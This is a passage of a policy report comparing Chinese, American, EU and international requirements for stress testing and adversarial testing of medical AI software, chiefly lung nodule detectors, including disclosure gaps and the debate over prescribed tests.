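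An appendix to the guideline names the databases a maker should describe, including the training, tuning, test and adversarial test sets. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include a stress set. For each database, the maker gives the source, the patients' ages, the scanners and settings, the number of normal and diseased cases, and how the cases divide by factors such as nodule size. These details would show which unusual patients a stress set contains, but not how the maker altered the scans in an adversarial set. A reviewer would have to find the type and strength of the alteration in the description of the test method.

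The guideline is much more specific about ordinary variation between scans. Makers should consider the following settings when they analyse detection:

| Factor | Range to consider |
|---|---|
| Tube voltage | 70–140 kV |
| Tube current | 10–400 mA |
| Slice thickness and spacing | Up to 5 mm |
| Reconstruction | Common lung and standard (soft-tissue) algorithms |
| Scanner | Mainstream manufacturers |

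These ranges are wide. If nothing else changes, a scan at 10 mA uses a fortieth of the X-rays of a scan at 400 mA, so its noise is about √40, or 6.3, times as strong. The thickest slices are thicker than the 4 mm nodules that are the smallest in the guideline's example. The maker has to gather real scans across these ranges or accept a narrower use. The data must also come from the north, south, east, west and centre of China, and makers may not pick scans to improve the result.

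Makers separately test how well a program detects nodules, sorts them by density, outlines them, measures them and locates them in the lung. Separate tests matter for the commercial program described earlier, whose sensitivity fell from 77.5% with one kernel to 31.5% with a sharper one. It still marked most of the important nodules on the sharp images but got their type wrong. A maker that reported only detection by kernel would have noticed little wrong.

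The guideline mentions breaking down detection results by nodule type and size together, but otherwise treats age, sex, scanner and dose one at a time. A weakness that appears only in some other combination could therefore go unnoticed.

The maker also has to show that it had enough training data, by plotting performance against the number of training scans until the curve flattens. This check is reasonable for common nodules but weak for rare ones. If rare cancers made up 2% of the total and more scans would raise their detection rate from 50% to 80%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points. The curve would therefore look flat long before the software had learned the rare types. A stress test is one of the few parts of the submission that could show that the software still misses them.

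### Who sets the pass mark

The nodule guideline sets no minimum score for either test or for the main test. Makers supply their own thresholds for detection and classification and explain where those came from. In one place, the guideline requires a kappa of at least "N%" without giving a value for N.

For outlining nodules, though, the guideline requires the whole 95% confidence interval of the average overlap to lie at or above the threshold. Suppose the maker sets the threshold at a Dice score of 0.80 and the software averages 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between nodules. The software passes on 100 nodules, where the interval runs from 0.81 to 0.87, but fails on 25, where it runs from 0.78 to 0.90. Makers must also report intervals for every other measure, but the guideline doesn't say that those intervals must clear the threshold. On a stress set of 30 cases, the software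 can pass or fail depending on whether they must.

Letting the maker set the threshold has some justification, since stress sets differ in difficulty and one national figure would not suit them all. But the maker also picks the cases, and it gains nothing by making either the cases or the threshold demanding. The guideline does not require radiologists to read the same stress set, though their scores would help a reviewer judge whether the software scored well because it is good or because the cases were easy.

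An application can continue after a poor result. If the training or test sample was too small, results fell well below the design target, or performance varied too much, the maker has to restrict the patients, setting or functions for which it seeks approval. It also has to analyse the errors and report how the missed nodules and false alarms would affect patients and how dangerous they would be. The limits on use then go in the instructions, and the guideline supplies a model sentence stating that the device has been found ineffective for a certain group, who should not use it. For groups with little data or poor results, the doctor is to reach the final conclusion from the patient's history, symptoms and other tests. This helps only if the doctor can tell beforehand that the patient belongs to such a group.

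### New versions

The guidance advises a maker that improves its own approved product to compare the two versions with the same procedure and the same test data. Any difference between the scores then comes from the software and not from the patients. Repeating this over several versions, however, brings back the problem of reused test sets.

Under the 2019 review points, major updates needed a new approval. A change to the algorithm usually counted as major. An update that only added training data counted as major if the difference in performance from the approved version was statistically significant. Otherwise the maker tested the update and released it under its own quality system. Makers of nodule software still have to distinguish algorithm updates from data updates, and major updates from minor ones, in their version numbers.

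A rule like that can miss a rare failure. In the example from the first section, the update detected 20 common cancers that the old version missed, but missed 10 rare ones that the old version detected. If the two versions disagree only on those 30 cancers, the change in sensitivity is not significant (p is about 0.10). A maker that looked only at overall sensitivity could therefore treat the update as minor. A fixed stress set would reveal the missed rare cancers.

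### Standards

Standards supply the vocabulary and procedures that the guidelines leave out. In 2022, the NMPA published the YY/T 1833 series on quality requirements and evaluation of AI medical devices. Part 1 defines 158 terms, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第1部分: 术语》解析*, an article explaining the standard. The terms cover basic technology, datasets, quality characteristics, quality evaluation and uses. Part 2 sets out how to document a dataset and assess its quality, as described in *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析*. Part 3 covers how doctors label cases.

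YY/T 1858 describes methods for testing the algorithms in lung-image software. The nodule guideline, which cited it as a draft, refers makers to it for the rules on when a software mark matches a radiologist's mark. Without a shared rule, two makers' sensitivity figures would not be comparable, even on the same scans. The guideline's reference list also includes two American guidance documents on detection software.

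Makers of other kinds of device can use *人工智能医疗器械性能评价通用方法专家共识(2023)*, an expert consensus on general test methods that also covers how to sample test data. Zhejiang University and the national institute that tests drugs and devices led the work. An expert consensus has less authority than a standard, but reviewers and test laboratories need a common method while standards are being developed.

China has since added a national standard for terms, GB/T 47941.1-2026. According to Cisema, a consultancy on Chinese product approval, it gives makers, test laboratories and reviewers a common reference. Its subjects include AI techniques and the datasets used to develop and test devices. Cisema's English summary uses the term "validation data", which the 2019 reviewers avoided, so a foreign maker should check a translated term against the Chinese before using it in an application.

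In 2025 the NMPA announced measures to support advanced devices, which China Daily (2025) published in English. They include research on standard datasets for AI devices, a faster route for urgent standards, and quicker revision of guidelines for products such as surgical robots and MRI systems. A revised guideline for MRI scanners of up to 3 Tesla followed on 23 June 2026, as Cisema's *China Expands MRI Registration Requirements Under New 2026 Review Guideline* (2026) reports. Standard datasets could improve stress testing more than further changes to the guidance text, because rare cases are the hardest for a single maker to collect. If several makers ran their software on one closed set of rare nodules, reviewers could compare the scores directly.

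Cisema lists four more documents that the CMDE released on 10 July 2023 for other products. One covers AI that streamlines ultrasound examinations, two cover pathology images, and one covers software that analyses blood cells by flow cytometry. Separate documents make sense because the cases that break a pathology program, such as badly stained slides, have no counterpart in CT. However, a maker of software for a less common test may find only the general guideline.

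### Language models

The device guidance fits language models badly. The 2019 review points cover software that works on "medical device data" (images and measurements produced by a device), alone or together with other data. *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, the draft inspection guide from Beijing's regulator, defines AI medical devices in the same way. A model that reads an X-ray together with the patient's history falls under this definition if it has a medical purpose. A chatbot that gives medical advice from a typed description of symptoms falls outside it because it uses no device data. Most of the altered-text tests in the previous section were run on models of this second kind.

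General rules on generative AI apply instead. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) lists China's interim measures on generative AI services and its rules on synthetic content and recommendation algorithms, alongside the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These rules cover all services, not medicine specifically, so they do not require developers to test a model by rewording a patient's complaint or inserting an invented blood test. The Shanghai association's standard on testing medical language models addresses robustness, but it is an industry standard that makers do not have to meet to sell a product.

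### How far the guidance binds

None of these guidelines has the force of law. Both the nodule guideline and *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, the guideline on clinical evaluation, state that the authorities do not enforce them as regulations. A maker can use another method if it submits detailed evidence that the method meets the rules. If it thinks a requirement doesn't apply to its product, it has to explain why and give a scientific basis. The standards are also voluntary, as the "T" in YY/T and GB/T indicates.

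In practice a maker has less freedom than this suggests, because it cannot sell a Class III device without registration and the reviewers work from the guideline. A maker may leave out the adversarial test, but it then has to justify the omission to a reviewer who expects one. For most companies it is probably cheaper to run the test, and they have more freedom in deciding how hard to make it.

Each registered device has a set of product technical requirements that bind the maker, who must produce the device to match them. For nodule software, these cover functions such as detection and measurement, and the limits on patients, scanners and settings. Stress and adversarial results are not listed there, as they belong to the supporting research on the algorithm. They can still have legal effect indirectly, because if a stress test leads the maker to exclude a type of patient or scanner, that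 limit goes into the technical requirements.

Little evidence of compliance is public, because the full test report goes to the reviewers. The instructions for use must summarise the test set, the overall sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and the results by lesion size, lesion type and scan settings, but the guideline does not require them to report the stress test or the adversarial test separately. Public approval records give details such as a device's name, maker, composition and intended use, from which an outsider cannot tell how many rare cancers the maker's stress set contained.

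Inspections could fill part of the gap. Under the Beijing draft, inspectors would check that one manager has overall charge of data processing, that different people mark, review and arbitrate cases, and that the company keeps records of their training and assessment. The draft's checklist also includes stress tests and adversarial tests. But it is a consultation draft for one city, and a stress test report in the files would show only that a test took place, not that its cases were hard enough to be useful. A hospital that wants to know how the software handled carcinoids or very noisy scans would have to ask the maker for the report.

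## Requirements in the United States, the European Union and international standards

China's nodule guideline names both stress testing and adversarial testing. American and European rules mostly state what a manufacturer's evidence must show and let the manufacturer choose the tests. The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which names adversarial examples. But its article on them will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and lawmakers are still debating how much of the Act device manufacturers should have to follow.

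### Detection software in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA has two guidance documents on detection software. *Clinical Performance Assessment* covers studies of doctors using the software, and *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers the 510(k) application and tests of the software on its own.

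The first document covers software that marks possible abnormalities, such as nodules on CT. It does not cover software that gives a diagnosis, moves urgent scans to the top of a list or helps staff take the image. Makers may use another approach that satisfies the law, and "should" in the text means only that the FDA recommends something.

Some passages in the guidance restate a binding regulation on image analyzers in Class II, the middle of three American risk classes. The maker must set its test methods and data in advance, describe them, and show that the device improves doctors' performance. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images taken in different ways, for the maker to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. The FDA's order moving such analyzers into Class II lists software for mammograms,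 breast ultrasound, and X-rays of lung nodules and tooth decay. The guidance covers CT nodule software, but the order does not list it. The FDA's regulations on triage software contain a similar requirement for important groups.

This is the closest equivalent in US law to a mandatory stress test set, but it specifies no minimum number of cases. A wide confidence interval based on 30 carcinoids could therefore satisfy it.

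In the FDA guidance, a "stress test" is a reader study that includes additional difficult cases, all within the device's intended use. For example, a study of software that detects bowel polyps of many sizes might include additional small polyps. The study measures how well doctors perform with the software, so the software could do badly on the difficult cases by itself and still help overall.

The FDA warns that a stress test can exaggerate the benefit of software. Suppose radiologists find 95% of ordinary cancers and 50% of difficult ones, and the software raises these figures to 96% and 70%. If 5% of cancers in the clinic are difficult, the software raises overall sensitivity by about 2 percentage points. In a study where half the cancers are difficult, the increase is 10.5 points. The agency still encourages stress tests because they show how software performs in important subgroups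 and need fewer cases.

Equivalence is a weak standard for rare cases. Makers can compare their software with unaided doctors or directly with the predicate. If nobody tested the predicate on rare tumours, matching it on typical patients does not show how well the new software performs on those tumours. But the FDA invites makers to submit study plans in advance, so its reviewers can object to an easy set of cases before the study begins.

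### The 2025 draft and the cybersecurity rules

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) would apply far more widely, to any device with at least one AI software function. It is still a draft, labelled "Not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the guidance documents it intends to publish if resources allow.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends that applications include performance validation, a risk management plan, and labelling that explains the software's limits. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, describes recommendations that cover a device from design to maintenance. Makers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers will ask, but neither makers nor reviewers can treat it as settled policy.

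The FDA also links attacks on AI models to cybersecurity in the draft. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the threats, including data poisoning, model theft, and model evasion. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, which is what worst-case perturbations do. The list also includes performance drift, which can happen without an attacker. AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document, helps makers of machine-learning devices work out which threats apply to them.

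Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. Their makers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how to document this. The guidance is final but not binding, as the security company Blue Goat Cyber points out. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the February 2026 revision as a minor update to match new quality management rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, the guidance mandates no specific technical measures.

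A maker could therefore deal with evasion by controlling who can change a file, without running an attack such as PGD on its model. That may be sensible for software that reads scans straight from a hospital's own scanners. It is much weaker where the person who sends the image stands to gain from a wrong answer, as in the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, because access controls don't stop someone who has permission to submit images.

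### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

The European Union's (2026) Medical Device Regulation, as consolidated on 1 January 2026, applies directly to manufacturers in every member state. Most software that informs a diagnosis falls into a class that needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments designate to assess products. Under the general safety and performance requirements, software must be repeatable, reliable and fit for its intended use. Manufacturers must follow the state of the art in risk management, information security, verification and validation.

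Those requirements do not name stress testing or adversarial testing, but they can still lead to one of them. If a maker finds in its risk analysis that scars from old surgery cause false alarms, it has to reduce that risk and show that it has done so. But no clause prompts the maker to look for scars if nobody thinks of them.

The AI Act is more explicit. It treats a medical device with AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Article 15 has three parts that matter here:

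| Subject | What makers must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and declare it, with the measures used, in the instructions |
| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings |
| Cybersecurity | Protect it against unauthorised interference, including, where appropriate, data poisoning and adversarial examples |

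The robustness clause fits noisy scans and missing data, and the cybersecurity clause fits worst-case perturbations. Neither sets an attack strength or a pass mark, and the words "where appropriate" let a maker argue that its product faces no such threat. The Act does not use the term "stress test". Its articles on testing and data come closest to requiring one. They require the maker to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, using data that represent the patients and places where the system will work. But a representative test set contains few rare cases, as earlier examples showed.

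The Act would also let notified bodies see the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run tests themselves if the maker's own were unsatisfactory. These powers could be more useful than any wording on robustness, because an assessor could run PGD, a stronger attack, on a model whose maker had run only FGSM. This depends on the notified bodies having staff who can run such tests.

Makers do not need separate approvals under EU device law and the AI Act. In 2025 a group of national device regulators and the EU's AI Board issued joint, non-binding guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, cites question 27 of the guidance in support of a single procedure in which the assessment under device law also covers the AI Act's requirements.

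### When the AI Act will apply to devices

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

Software already on the market on that date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. The effect of this exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change, because makers often retrain medical AI. If adding training data does not count, a product could remain exempt from Article 15 for years while its behaviour on rare cases changes with every version. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. That deadline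 could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

The requirements may be reduced before they apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a readable copy of the amendments, includes a power to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products covered by a law that gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has to identify those cases by 2 August 2027. Device law already requires reliable software and information security, so parts of Article 15 may be redundant. However, the general device requirements do not mention adversarial examples, so it would be difficult to argue that they give equal protection against them.

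The amendments also treat some products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as automatically satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but that act excludes medical devices.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which is still under discussion, would revise the device laws and move them to the other section of the AI Act's two-part list of product laws. Makers of products in Section A must meet Article 15 directly, while only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission wants the device rules to be the main framework. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March to move the device laws to Section B, but the July amendments left them in Section A.

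Parliament's health committee voted on the subject on 3 December 2026, by 28 to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a report in Romanian, says that members backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and want the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can negotiate with the member states.

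If the device laws move, test requirements could return through common specifications, which are detailed rules that makers must follow unless they can justify an equally good alternative. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects these to play an important part in regulating AI devices. A common specification could require a stress set for nodule software, which Article 15 is worded too generally to do.

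### International principles and standards

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European and Chinese authorities, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a 2021 list from American, Canadian and British regulators. Under the principles, test sets should be independent of training sets, and tests should show how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions, taking account of important subgroups, the equipment and possible confounding factors. The principles are not binding and don't mention stress testing or adversarial testing by name, but a manufacturer would find it hard to follow the principle on clinical conditions without testing on unusual patients and scanners.

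The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes statistical tests, formal proofs and trials with human judges. Part 2, a 2023 standard, covers the proofs. The user defines a range of inputs, for example every scan that differs from a given one by at most one grey level per pixel, and a property such as "the answer stays the same". The method then tries to prove that the property holds throughout the range. Proofs for large networks take a great deal of computation, and they have the same limits as the certified bounds described earlier. The standard sets no pass marks for medical use.

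The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for medical equipment, has been drafting two documents on medical AI. IEC 63450 covers the technical verification and validation of AI-enabled devices, and IEC 63521 covers the evaluation of their performance. These could matter more to manufacturers than ISO/IEC 24029, because regulators can recognise a device standard and accept compliance with it as evidence. In Europe, the July amendments also require the European Commission to request AI standards without undue delay.

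In a 2023 publication advising governments on regulating AI for health, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a clear statement of intended use, validation on data from outside the development set, and checks for bias and error before release. WHO also ran a focus group from 2018 to 2023 with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The group planned to compare products on test data that developers could not see, but its reports are advisory and no maker has to submit a product.

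| Text | Legal force | Products covered | Tests named |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation on image analyzers | Binding | Certain detection software | Neither, but enough cases from important groups |
| FDA detection guidance | Recommendation | Detection software in radiology | Stress test, as a study of doctors |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft | Any device with AI software | Evasion, as a security threat |
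| Medical Device Regulation | Binding | All medical devices in the EU | Neither |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for devices from August 2028 | AI devices that need a notified body | Adversarial examples, and robustness in general |
| IMDRF principles | Recommendation | Machine-learning devices | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Neural networks in any field | Robustness tests and proofs |

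### What approved devices disclose

The public sees only a summary of the evidence behind an FDA approval. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 mentioned that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups. For 93 devices, there was no public report of testing at more than one site. For 59, the summary omitted the number of test cases, and the median among the other 71 was 300.

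If half of those 300 cases were cancers and 2% of the cancers were of rare types, the test would contain only three rare cancers.

Summaries of later approvals don't seem to report patient characteristics any better. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices approved up to 2023. In that review, 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% left out their age. Detailed results of the performance studies appeared in 46.1%.

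Neither survey counted tests on altered inputs, so there is no comparable figure for robustness. A missing result does not prove that the maker skipped the test, because makers keep some results confidential and FDA reviewers see the full application. The surveys do show that hospitals can check little before they buy.

*From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter on American radiology rules, gives the main test results for BriefCase, a cleared triage program that flags suspected pneumothorax. In a test on 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed the condition, its sensitivity was 94.2%, so it missed eight cases. In the public X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. If the same was true here, about 28 patients had no drain. If all eight missed cases were among them, sensitivity for untreated patients was 71%. There is no evidence that this happened, but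 the main results would be the same if it had.

Less information about medical AI products is public in Europe than in the United States. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documents for 14 radiology products approved in Europe on how much they revealed about the product, its data and its risks. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The AI Act would give buyers more information, because a product's instructions would have to state its tested accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people.

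### Fixed tests or risk analysis

Some regulators and researchers want the rules to prescribe the tests because makers have a conflict of interest. A company that picks its own rare cases, perturbations and threshold can pass without doing anything dishonest. The same model can do far better under FGSM than under PGD, so a rule that requires "robustness" without naming a method allows almost any result. Prescribed tests would also let hospitals compare products. In the current European dispute, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on 3 December that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such testing, which is a reason to discount the warning somewhat but not to dismiss it.

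Industry prefers to let each device's risk analysis determine which tests are needed. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer. MedTech Europe argues that the software's maker must already show clinical validity and manage safety under device law, so a separate approval route for the AI part would repeat that work without adding a safety check. This is a stronger objection to separate procedures than to the tests themselves. Team-NB already describes a single procedure, and a test repeats earlier work only if the maker has already run it, which outsiders usually can't find out.

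There are good arguments against prescribing specific tests. The cases that break a glucose monitor have little in common with those that break a nodule detector, so a general rule would have to be vague or very long. Developers can also train a model for a known test, which raised scores in the MedMNIST-C study. A legal pass mark for worst-case attacks could push manufacturers to use adversarial training that makes their models detect fewer cancers on ordinary scans. Technical rules also go out of date quickly. For example, a standard written around the FGSM attack in 2015 would have been outdated by 2018.

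The cost of testing matters most for rare diseases, where the tests are also most needed. For some tumours, a small company may never find the 300 or so cases needed to show a miss rate below 1%. A fixed minimum number of cases could keep the only product for such a disease off the market. The health committee wants to halve assessment fees for small companies that make devices for rare diseases or children, a sign that cost is already a concern without new tests.

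The two sides disagree mainly about whether a reviewer can recognise a weak risk analysis, and less about whether unusual patients matter. An experienced reviewer can ask why the data for a nodule detector include no patients with lung scars, but only if the reviewer sees the data and not just a list of hazards and passing scores. The disclosure figures give some reason to doubt that reviewers can spot a weak analysis, although the figures describe what the public sees and not what reviewers see.

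It seems better for regulators to prescribe what makers report and leave the choice of test cases to the risk analysis. Every maker would state which hazards it tested, how many cases it had for each, what it altered and how strongly, which threshold it set beforehand, and how the software scored. This would take little work beyond the tests themselves, and a reviewer or hospital could see whether a product described as "robust" had been tested only with mild noise. For common products such as nodule and mammography software, regulators could also test each one on a shared, closed set of rare cases. Someone would have to pay to collect those cases and replace them as they become less useful, and neither the American nor the European rules assign that job to anyone.
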